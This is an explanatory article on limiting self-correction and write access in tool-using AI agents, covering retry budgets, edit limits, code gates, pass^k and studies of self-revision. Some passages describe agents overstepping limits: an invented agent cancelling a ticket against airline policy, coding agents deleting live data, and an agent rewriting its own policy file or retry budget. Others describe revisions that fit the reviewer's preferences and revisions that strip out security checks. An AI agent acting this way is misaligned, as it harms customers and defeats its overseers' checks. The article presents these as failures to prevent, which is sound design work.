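# Limits on self-correction and write access in AI agents that use tools

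## What are bounded self-correction and gated writes?

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model chooses again. Such agents edit code, answer customers and manage accounts. They can redo their own work for as long as the loop runs, and they can make changes outside themselves, some of them permanent. Bounded self-correction means letting an agent revise its work only a fixed number of times, and often only in certain places. Gated writes are changes that must pass a check in ordinary code before they happen. The two are related because any attempt at a correction may also make such a change.

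### The loop, and the difference between reading and writing

A language model produces only text. To give it tools, a developer supplies a list of functions with their names, descriptions and arguments, and the model can then output a structured call, such as `get_reservation_details` with a reservation number. The program around the model, called the harness, parses the call, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message or the harness stops it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) summarizes this division of work as "Models propose, architectures dispose." Because everything the agent does to the outside world passes through ordinary code, a developer can put limits there.

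Some tools only read data. Others write, which means they change something outside the model, such as a file, a database record or a payment. A mistaken write remains after the run ends, whereas a mistaken read usually wastes a little time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, is built around this difference. In its airline half, the agent receives the airline's written policy and has six write tools and seven others for working with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

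The tools enforce only part of that policy. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the function returns an error. But the booking function accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the correct number depends on the passenger's membership and cabin class. A permissive tool is one that executes any well-formed call, even one the written policy forbids.

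### One forbidden cancellation

In an invented run, modelled loosely on that benchmark, a customer has a basic economy ticket that she bought six days ago without insurance. The airline lets customers cancel such a ticket only within 24 hours of booking. She writes that she bought it last night and would like to cancel.

With no restrictions, the model calls the read tool and gets a record showing that the booking was made six days ago. It should stop there, but it relies on what the customer said and calls `cancel_reservation`. The function checks that the reservation exists, sets its status to "cancelled" and returns the updated record. The model then writes a polite confirmation.

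Nothing in the log looks wrong, but the database now holds a silent wrong state, a wrong change to the data that raised no error. Such failures are common. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) classified 78% of a small model's failures on similar airline tasks as silent wrong states. More than a ticket can be at stake, since coding agents have deleted live company data with valid commands.

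### Adding a planner and a reviewer

The developer's first remedy is to split the work into roles. A planner decides the steps: fetch the reservation, compare the booking time with the policy, and cancel only if the rule allows it or otherwise explain. An executor carries out the steps with tools, and a reviewer checks the result. All three may be the same model with different instructions. When the reviewer is a model, it acts as a judge, a model call that gives a verdict on a plan, an action or a result.

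Designers also restrict what each role may read. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes an architecture in which the planner never receives execution output, the executor receives only its own subtask, and a judge receives the item under review and the matching specification but no transcript.

For the airline, an explicit comparison step makes the executor less likely to skip the date. A reviewer with access to the reservation record can also detect that the ticket is six days old, but if it reviews only finished work, the agent will already have cancelled the ticket. The developer can move the review before the write, but a judge that reads the customer's message may accept the customer's claim, as the executor did. Afoud and Wu make this point more generally about their own judges, which shared the executor's blind spots because they ran on the same model at the same settings.

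Checks on single steps also don't protect against a bad plan. One of Afoud and Wu's test questions required a chain of four lookups to reach the explorer Sebastian Cabot. The plan's third step was meant to find who had explored "the region" found in step two, but step two had returned a person. Every completed step still passed its checks because it gave a non-empty answer of the right type from a retrieved document. The chain led to James Cook instead and never recovered. An airline plan that leaves out the 24-hour rule would fail in the same way, even if every step succeeded.

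### Adding a retry budget

If the reviewer runs before the write, it can reject the cancellation. The executor then revises its proposal, perhaps adding the customer's statement as a justification, and resubmits it. Each cycle of checking, rejection and revision is a repair round. Nothing in the loop itself ends the rounds. The run may use up tokens until an outside limit stops it, or the reviewer, whose verdicts can vary from call to call, may eventually approve the proposal.

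A retry budget is the fixed maximum number of repair rounds or steps the harness allows. The harness counts the rounds or steps, so nothing the model outputs can add another. With a budget of two repair rounds, the executor gets its first attempt and two revisions, and a third rejection ends the run.

In Afoud and Wu's design, an agent that exhausts its budget abstains and names the level of checking that failed. Nowaczyk recommends capping cost and elapsed time and recording a reason for every stop. The airline's system can then pass the request to a human clerk with the reason attached.

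A budget would not have prevented the forbidden cancellation in the unrestricted run, because it went through on the first attempt. The counter does not show whether the work is right. A budget will also end some runs that would have succeeded with one more round.

### Adding a limit on what the agent may edit

Some harnesses let an agent edit its own notes, instructions or code so that it does better on later requests. An airline agent like this could respond to repeated rejections by changing "24 hours" to "240 hours" in the policy file, or by raising its own retry budget. An edit limit prevents both changes. The developer lists the files the agent may change, such as its notes and draft replies, and makes everything else read-only, including the policy, the reviewer's instructions and the retry budget.

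The same thinking applies to tools. An agent that handles cancellations doesn't need a tool that changes passenger names, and Nowaczyk advises read-only access by default, with writes only for narrow, reversible operations. But this agent does need `cancel_reservation`. Permission to call it covers both allowed and forbidden cancellations, and if the developer removes the tool, the agent can't help customers who are entitled to cancel.

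### Adding a gate on the cancellation call

What is still missing is a check on this particular call. A gate is a check written as ordinary code that allows or blocks an action before it happens. Reddy and colleagues give an exact form for tool calls:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The gate function calls no model and writes nothing. When the executor proposes the cancellation, the harness holds the call and runs the gate, which looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy fare with no insurance, booked 144 hours ago. The gate doesn't consider the customer's claim about last night. It returns "reject", so the harness never runs the cancellation function. The model instead receives a structured reason, which it can use to explain the refusal to the customer.

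A gate still doesn't prevent every error. If the customer has two tickets and the agent tries to cancel the wrong one, the gate allows it as long as that ticket is eligible. If the agent fails to cancel a ticket that it should have cancelled, the gate has no call to inspect. A rule with an exception for "genuine hardship" cannot be written as a simple database check. And a mistake in the gate's code produces false blocks, which are refusals of legitimate writes.

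Blocking a write does not ensure that the agent completes its task. Reddy and colleagues describe one task on which the agent failed all five trials because the gate kept rejecting its writes and it never found a permitted plan. A retry budget would at least have ended those runs sooner.

Gates and judges both give verdicts on content, while a retry budget does not. Given the same call and the same data, a gate always returns the same verdict, without a model call, but if its rule is wrong, it will be wrong every time. A judge can handle questions that no one knows how to write as a rule, such as whether a reply actually answers the complaint, but each verdict requires a model call and may be mistaken in unpredictable ways.

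Afoud and Wu use a separate name, "guards", for loop controls of this last kind. The distinction matters in their experiment because the agents with gates also had a guard against repeating an identical tool call, so the results could not show whether the gates or the guard stopped the looping.

### Measuring whether an agent is dependable

The agent in the invented run would make its mistake only some of the time, because models sample their output with some randomness. The same agent may correctly refuse to cancel the ticket in one run and cancel it in the next. An average success rate doesn't show this inconsistency, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent runs, averaged over tasks.

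If an agent solves a task 70% of the time, its chance of succeeding five times in a row (pass^k, with k = 5) is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The older measure, pass@k, gives the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which here is 99.8%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep the one that works. An airline handles each request once, on live data, so pass^k is closer to the measure it needs.

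To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times, counts c successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Seven successes in ten runs give 21/252 for k = 5, or about 8%. That is well below 17%, which shows how noisy an estimate from ten runs is. The estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment.

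Pass^k is averaged over tasks, so it also depends on how an agent's failures are spread across them. An agent that solves every task 70% of the time has a pass^5 of 17%, while one that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 70%. Real agents fall somewhere between. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been far more reliable on some tasks than on others.

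Researchers still use the measure, for example in *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools reliably. But it misses whatever the benchmark's test for success misses. The original benchmark compares the final database with the expected one and looks for required facts in the replies. An agent can therefore get full marks even if it breaks policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm.

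### Where the ideas come from

The loop in its familiar form dates from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a Google model to alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation. For question answering, the model could only search Wikipedia, look up a string and submit an answer, so it could do little damage. It sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions. The experimenters capped runs at seven steps on one set of questions and five on another because they had found that more steps did not help. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation of why the method worked. It traces the gains to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, and finds no benefit from interleaving reasoning with action. The loop is still useful for connecting a model to tools, whether or not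 it improves reasoning.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction by having one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it, for at most four rounds. Average scores on a code optimisation task rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after the first round, but only to 27.9 after the second and 28.8 after the third. In mathematics there was almost no gain, largely because the model did not detect its own errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) divided the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores each attempt, and a third model that writes down lessons from a failed attempt for use in the next.

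The ideas behind restricted writes are much older. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that security engineers still teach. Least privilege means a program gets only the permissions its job requires, which is the reasoning behind edit limits and short tool lists. Complete mediation means the system checks that every access is authorized. A gate on every cancellation call applies this principle to an agent. One of the paper's opening examples is an airline reservation system in which a clerk may cancel bookings only for people whose names the clerk can supply.

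Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless something explicitly permits it, has had a more mixed reception. Reddy and colleagues designed their harness to let a write through when a gate crashes, so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate requests. A harness that followed the principle would refuse the write, and some customers with valid cancellations would have to wait.

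## When does another round of correction help, and when does it do harm?

When a reviewer or a gate rejects a piece of work, the harness usually lets the agent try again. The new attempt may fix a mistake, but it may also spoil correct work, since reviewers sometimes reject that too. A retry budget limits the number of retries without changing the odds that any one of them will help or harm. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes those odds with a small probability model that can be worked out by hand. The model explains much of the dispute over self-correction that began in 2023.

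### The odds in a single round

The model has four parameters. Two describe the reviewer. The false acceptance rate, ρ0, is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false rejection rate, ρ1, is the chance that it rejects a right one. The other two describe the repairer, the model call that revises the answer. α is the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and β is the chance that it breaks a right one. Every answer counts as either right or wrong, which suits a sum or a program with tests better than an essay.

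Let b be the probability that the current answer is right. If the answer is wrong, which has probability 1 − b, a repair fixes it with probability α. If it is right, a repair breaks it with probability β. The expected gain from one more round is therefore

G = (1 − b)α − bβ

Setting G to zero gives the break-even belief:

b* = α / (α + β)

Another round helps on average when b is below the break-even point b*, and does harm when b is above it. b* doesn't depend on either of the reviewer's error rates. A better reviewer helps the harness estimate b more accurately, but only a better repairer changes b*.

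A competent repairer with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1 has a break-even point b* of 0.8. If half the answers in a batch are right and the repairer repairs every answer in every round, the share of right answers (the batch's validity) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 after one round and 0.725 after two. Further rounds bring it closer to 0.8 but never above it. A bad repairer with α = 0.2 and β = 0.6 has a break-even point of 0.25. It lowers the validity of a batch that starts at 0.70 to 0.34 after one round and 0.27 after two, but it would raise the validity of a batch that starts at 0.10 to 0.22 after one round.

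Each round multiplies the distance to b* by 1 − α − β, which is 0.5 for the competent repairer and 0.2 for the bad one. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* gives a similar formula, in which the gap between accuracy and its ceiling shrinks by a constant factor each round, and reports that it closely fits measured curves across several models and datasets.

Each round also takes tokens and time. Wu and colleagues account for this with a threshold τ, the smallest gain that justifies another round, which lowers the stopping point to (α − τ) / (α + β). If a round has to add at least five percentage points, the harness should stop the competent repairer at 0.7 instead of 0.8.

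### Estimating b from votes

The harness can't see whether an answer is right, so it has to estimate b. In Wu and colleagues' design it puts the same answer to the reviewer eight times and counts the acceptances. With a prior probability p that the answer is right, and s acceptances out of M votes, Bayes' rule gives

b = p(1 − ρ1)^s ρ1^(M−s) / [p(1 − ρ1)^s ρ1^(M−s) + (1 − p)ρ0^s (1 − ρ0)^(M−s)]

Suppose the prior probability that the answer is right is 0.5, the false acceptance rate is 0.3 and the false rejection rate is 0.2. For six acceptances and two rejections, the term for a right answer is 0.8^6 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0105, and the term for a wrong one is 0.3^6 × 0.7^2, or about 0.0004. The updated probability that the answer is right, b, is then about 0.97, so the harness should stop. With four acceptances and four rejections, b is about 0.25, so the competent repairer should try again.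 The repairer has a 0.9 chance of keeping a right answer right and a 0.4 chance of fixing a wrong one, so the prior for the next round of voting is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4, or roughly 0.53.

With five votes, a majority has accepted the answer, but b is 0.76, just under the competent repairer's break-even point of 0.8, so the rule calls for another repair. With the bad repairer, the rule clearly calls for stopping at five votes, and at four votes repairing and stopping are about equally good. The two repairers therefore need different vote thresholds.

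A developer needs all four numbers to use the rule. Wu and colleagues estimate α and β from up to 300 pairs of answers, before and after repair, that are labeled for correctness. They infer the reviewer's two error rates without labels by looking for two clusters in the vote counts, a high one for right answers and a low one for wrong ones.

### What happened when small models ran the loop

The experiments used open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and in most of them the same model wrote and reviewed the answers. In the main stress setting, the experimenters deliberately caused the damage by altering a number or a condition in the repairer's copy of each problem, while the reviewer and the final scoring used the original. One problem involved a charge for every 10 minutes. The reviewer gave the first answer, 75 dollars, only four of eight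 votes, though it was right. The repairer's copy had 17 minutes instead of 10, so the repairer answered 40 dollars, and the reviewer gave that wrong answer six votes.

In the stress setting, which included sabotage, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 school arithmetic problems fell from 70.0% to 24.6% after one forced repair round and to 11.6% after five. With the stopping rule, accuracy in this setting was 72.2%, with an average of 0.72 repair rounds. Without the sabotage, five forced rounds raised the same model's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5% on a set of 200 problems.

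Wu and colleagues lead with the 60.6-point gap between their rule and five forced rounds of repair. That comparison makes the rule look good because the forced loop rewrites even answers that every vote accepted. A loop that stopped once a majority accepted the answer reached 69.0%, and no repair reached 70.0%. In this setting, the rule did well mostly by leaving answers unchanged. Its margin over no repair was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so there may be no real improvement.

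The model's predictions of validity were too high in both settings. The rates measured in the first stress round (α = 0.32, β = 0.79) imply that validity should settle near 0.29, but it had fallen to 0.12 by round three. In the undisturbed setting, the first-round rates imply validity of about 0.94 after five rounds, but the measured value was 0.875. The chance of fixing a wrong answer in that setting fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, presumably because earlier rounds had fixed the easy errors. A harness that measures α once and treats it as constant will overestimate the benefit of later rounds.

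A different failure appeared when a Llama model reviewed its own answers. It accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones, barely better than chance. The two clusters of vote counts almost completely overlapped, and the false rejection rate was estimated at 0.08 when it was actually 0.61. The harness therefore treated each rejection as strong evidence of a mistake and kept repairing answers that were mostly right. Validity ended at 0.223, compared with 0.803 for no repair. Collecting more votes didn't help, since the estimate from 120 answers had been 0.27, closer to the true rate than the estimate from 300.

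For such cases Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that needs no estimates. The harness keeps the best answer so far and replaces it only when a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. An answer that starts with four votes can't be replaced, since a rival would need nine. The fallback brought the Llama setting back to 0.793, and it finished no more than two points below no repair in any of seven settings. Because it is cautious, it does worse than forced repair when repair works, as in the undisturbed setting, where it reached 0.810 against 0.875 for five forced rounds. The margin of five may also do less well elsewhere, because the experimenters chose it by replaying those same seven settings. The fallback also requires that the harness can return to the old answer, which is possible with a draft or a proposed tool call but not with a ticket that the agent has already cancelled.

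### Can acceptance rise while validity falls?

Wu and colleagues warn that a reviewer's acceptance rate can keep climbing while true validity sinks, and they draw a chart in which validity peaks and then declines under a rising acceptance curve. Their own equations rule this out unless something changes along the way. If Q is the share of answers that are right, the average share of accepting votes is

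A = ρ0 + J × Q, where J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1

J measures how well the reviewer tells right from wrong. It is positive for any reviewer better than chance, so if the error rates stay fixed, A rises exactly when Q rises. Wu and colleagues name a low J as one possible cause of the divergence, but a low J only makes A respond less to changes in Q. At J = 0.1, a 50-point fall in validity produces a 5-point fall in acceptance. Noise could hide that fall in a small sample, but it would not produce a steady climb in acceptance. Fixed error rates do not explain the peak either, because when α and β sum to no more than 1, validity moves towards b* in one direction only.

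Acceptance can rise while validity falls only if the reviewer's error rates change between rounds. Suppose validity falls from 0.70 to 0.60 while false acceptance doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and false rejection stays at 0.2. Acceptance then rises from 0.65 to 0.72. This could easily happen, because the repairer reads the reviewer's feedback in every round and may learn to produce revisions that fit the reviewer's preferences. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had one model revise essays using feedback from another, which also scored them, and found that the scores diverged from human ratings of the same essays over successive rounds.

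Even when the rates are constant, a single answer can gain votes when it goes wrong, as the 40-dollar answer did. But in the stress runs, 24% of the repairs that broke a right answer still won a majority of the eight votes, while independent votes at the measured false acceptance rate of 0.36 would give about 12%. This suggests either that votes on the same answer tend to agree with one another, which the Bayesian update assumes they don't, or that broken answers are more convincing than ordinary wrong ones.

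Drift also makes the stopping rule fail. In another test, the experimenters cut the first drafts short and began altering the repairer's copy only in round three. Validity rose from 0.45 to 0.87 by round two, then fell to 0.12 by round six. The rule, working from first-round estimates, finished at 0.693. *CyberCorrect* (2026) instead borrows from control engineering. A "convergence judge" decides when to stop, and the designers measure how far corrections overshoot or oscillate. But its error detector also works without the true answer, so it could drift too. The only sure way to notice drift is to check a sample of answers against the truth from time to time.

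### The dispute over unaided self-correction

The case against letting models correct themselves comes mainly from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In its experiments, models reviewed their own answers with no outside information and then answered again. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school arithmetic after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, where the wrong options tend to look plausible on a second reading.

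Huang and colleagues attributed the gains reported in earlier papers to how the experiments were set up. In *Reflexion* and one other study, the harness checked each answer against the correct one and stopped revising as soon as the model got it right. In the repair model, this sets β to zero and b* to 1, so no round can do harm. With the same help, GPT-4's score on the arithmetic rose to 97.5%. On one *Self-Refine* task, the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any correction, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

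*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) re-examines GPT-4's drop on arithmetic after revision, from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the revision fixed between zero and nine answers and broke between eight and 17. GPT-4 may have been fairly good at fixing errors but had very few to fix. When 95% of answers are right, the share of wrong answers fixed must be 19 times the share of right answers broken to keep accuracy from falling, compared with three times at 75%. At 95%, if revision breaks more than one in 19 right answers, accuracy falls even if every wrong answer is fixed.

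The usual reply is that agents seldom work unaided, since they can run tests and call tools. Huang and colleagues themselves recommended using such feedback. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models the error messages from failing tests and let them revise. All seven improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set of programming problems and 16 to 30 on another. The models fixed about 77% of errors from undefined names but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong result, so α, the chance of fixing an error, depends heavily on the type of error.

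This is good evidence that error messages help with repair, but it doesn't show whether further correction does harm. The harness stopped as soon as the tests passed, and the same tests produced the final score, so no right answer ever went back for revision. The studies that Huang and colleagues criticised had the same limitation, but they relied on an answer key, which nobody has in practice, whereas developers often do have tests. Where the tests are incomplete, the loop will stop on some wrong programs that pass them.

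Newer models are better at correcting themselves unaided, but only on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the unaided test with five models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to solve but easy to check by substitution. All five models improved, and revision made at most 2.1% of the answers go from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its clue on about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result. Huang and colleagues thought self-correction failed mainly because models can't judge their own answers. That still looks right for tasks where checking is as hard as solving.

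*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a broader test on 29 open models. One unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. The counts published in these studies are enough to calculate α, β and b* for individual models.

| Model and task | Right before | α | β | b* | Right after one round |
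|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic (Zhang) | 17.4% | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions (Zhang) | 89.3% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 0.74 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 84.0% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 85.1% |
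| Qwen2.5 3B, arithmetic under stress (Wu and colleagues) | 70.0% | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 24.6% |

In the two Llama rows, both models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones about three and a half times as often as the larger one, but it still gained 25 points because it had so few right answers to lose. The larger model lost a point. Strong models may have a second disadvantage. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that weaker models fix their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose remaining errors are harder to correct. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

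α and β can also change with the prompt, even for the same model. Zhang tried five wordings of the request to revise on the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, and pressing the model to change its answer broke more answers than it fixed. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model.

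Because the risk varies so much between cases, Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to ask for a revision. The results were mixed. For one model on the reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the classifier raised it to 86.0%. For another model on causal reasoning, revising every answer would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but that entire gain was lost when the classifier was used.

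Even when a round of correction helps, a fresh attempt using the same number of tokens may help more. Huang and colleagues found that several copies of a model debating arithmetic problems reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) made a similar comparison for code quality, giving every technique the same number of model calls. Generating several programs and picking the best with an automatic ranking matched or beat self-refinement in nearly every comparison on measures that the ranking didn't use. Kadam also compared 66 published techniques with this method, and one beat it by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce.

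### Code that passes its tests and grows less secure

The repair model scores an answer on one property, but a program has several, and a loop driven by failing tests can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. In *HardSecBench* (2026), models writing code for hardware usually got it working within one or two rounds of feedback, but its security barely improved. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model MiniMax-2.5 wrote software for the web protocol HTTP. When it had tests to work against, its program passed them all, but 42% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 25% when it had no tests. The suggested explanation is that repairs made to pass the tests created new vulnerabilities in the same part of the code. This result covers only one model and one protocol, and the figure was 25% again under a further test condition.

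Longer chains of revision show a clearer decline. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten programs they had vetted as secure and had GPT-4o "improve" each one ten times in a row. The programs averaged 2.1 flaws each in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. In one chain, the model removed the bounds checks from a memory routine at the first request for more speed. Requests for new features produced 158 flaws in all, and requests for better security still produced 38. No failing test prompted any of these revisions. Because the programs were sound at the start, b was close to 1, and the revisions had little to fix but could still introduce flaws.

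In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 programs and got a similar result for GPT-4o: 43.7% of chains ended with more flaws than they began with. For three other models, two of them from 2025, the figure was between 4% and 11%. But that count included only critical and high-severity flaws, so it doesn't prove that newer models are safer.

They then tested whether checks between rounds would help. With GPT-5-Nano and no checks, 12.5% of chains lost some security in ways that a scanner for known flaws would miss. The share was 22.9% when the harness accepted only revisions that passed the tests, and 20.8% when it accepted only revisions in which the scanner found nothing new. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted the function that validated user input. The scanner missed this because it looks for known bad patterns, and a missing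 check isn't one. The increases are uncertain because another model judged the losses and, if each condition covered 96 chains, as in the main experiment, the difference between using no checks and requiring revisions to pass the tests is only ten chains.

Checks between rounds can still help. In the studies that Kadam reviewed, correction loops driven by a code analyser kept programs working mainly when tests or a similar check screened the revisions. In Kadam's own comparison, though, such a loop beat simple resampling only on the analyser's own counts, and a judge rated its code lower for every model.

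To reduce the hidden losses, Chen and colleagues listed the functions and checks that security depends on and had the harness reject any revision that removed one. Together with the tests, the scanner, a limit on the size of each change and a record of past failures, this brought the losses down to 2.1%. The harness rejected 39% of the proposed revisions, and the agent completed 77% of the requested changes, down from 100%.

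## How many attempts should an agent get?

Ideally, a harness would stop once another repair was more likely to break the work than to fix it, but few harnesses estimate when that happens. Most allow a fixed number of repairs, often three or five, and the papers that describe them rarely justify the number. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice by letting several tools make up to ten repairs.

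### How much each round adds

The experiment tested four published tools and a plain chat loop on writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. One tool, OpenCodeInterpreter, ran in two versions. Each set-up used three inexpensive models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini). A program checked every attempt, and the loop ended when an attempt passed. The table shows the percentage rise in completed tasks from the previous round, averaged over the three models. The last column is a rough calculation from those averages.

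| Set-up | Repair 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | Share of ten-round gain reached by repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 77% |
| INTERVENOR, writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91% |
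| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 97% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 96% |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the gain and that repairs after the fifth to seventh add almost nothing. Three repairs were enough for four of the six set-ups. A cap of three would have lost about a quarter of the gain in the plain chat loop and a third in INTERVENOR, though INTERVENOR's total gain was small.

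Most of the 871% rise came from information that the first prompt had left out. In that version, the model wrote its first program without seeing the tests, and very few programs passed. The first repair prompt then included the test output. In the other version, the model had the tests from the start, so it had little left to gain from repair. Huang and colleagues found the same problem in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks.

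For any one tool, the three models' scores levelled off at about the same round, even when they started far apart. On code translation, for example, Qwen3.5 began near 30% and Gemma 4 near 85%. This is probably because a repair can draw only on what the checker reports. The first failure message gives most of the new information, and later ones often repeat an error that the model has already failed to understand. Better feedback may therefore help more than extra rounds. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the cause of an error before rewriting, it gained 12.2 points in two rounds, compared with 6.7 when it got only the error message. Some of that difference may be noise, since the first-attempt scores also varied between runs.

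Kiecker and colleagues go further and say that the tool matters more than the model, but their evidence is weak: they tested three cheap models, mostly with one run per set-up. In Arimbur's experiment the harness was the same for every model, yet Llama 3.1 8B eventually fixed 30% of the programs it first got wrong and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 73%. Models can also differ in how soon they stop improving. In *RESKILL* (2026), smaller models kept improving in later rounds, while Qwen3-4B had nearly levelled off by the middle of the budget. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that, among newer models, GPT-6 Sol gained 20 points from feedback in sessions of about three minutes, while DeepSeek V4 gained 6 points in sessions of about 29 minutes, with over twenty times as much thinking.

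The success rate also depends on the kind of error. Arimbur's models fixed about 66% of syntax errors, a lower rate than for undefined names but a higher one than for wrong results. The rate for wrong results rose to 63% in a set of shorter problems. Overall, two repair attempts achieved 76% to 95% of the gain from four.

### When a higher cap buys nothing

In *AGENTDRC*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the cap on iterations for an agent that corrects chip layouts that break manufacturing rules. An iteration is a single tool action, such as moving a component or running the rule checker, so it is smaller than a repair round. With GPT-5 mini, the agent succeeded in 25.2% of runs at a cap of 4, 30.4% at 6, 28.3% at 8 and 30.4% at 10. Between caps of 4 and 10, the cost per run rose from $0.041 to $0.093, and the cost per success rose from about $0.16 to $0.31.

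A cap of 4 was too low because many fixes needed more steps. By 6, runs that had started in the right direction had usually finished, and runs on a wrong path rarely recovered after that. The dip at 8 is probably chance variation between separate sets of runs. Liu and colleagues attribute it to "over-exploration", but their loop stops as soon as the layout is clean and otherwise returns the best layout found, so a run that succeeds within six iterations would also succeed under a cap of eight.

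A higher cap on rounds of revision seemed to lower scores in *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026). In this system, a model writes instructions for a task, tests them against checks it also wrote, and revises them. With Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of social reasoning tasks, the score was 82.7% with up to three rounds, 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. The same model scored 81.6% without any instructions, so with a cap of five or ten rounds, the instructions lowered its score.

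Yan and colleagues think the later revisions overfitted the home-made checks. That is plausible, because on another benchmark those checks agreed with the hidden tests in only 61% of cases. Their harness also returns the last version, whatever its score. The differences are a few points in a single sweep, so the size of the decline is uncertain. A high cap mostly wastes money when the check is accurate and the harness keeps the best result, but it can also make the work worse when the check is a rough guess and the harness keeps the latest result.

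### Repairing or starting again

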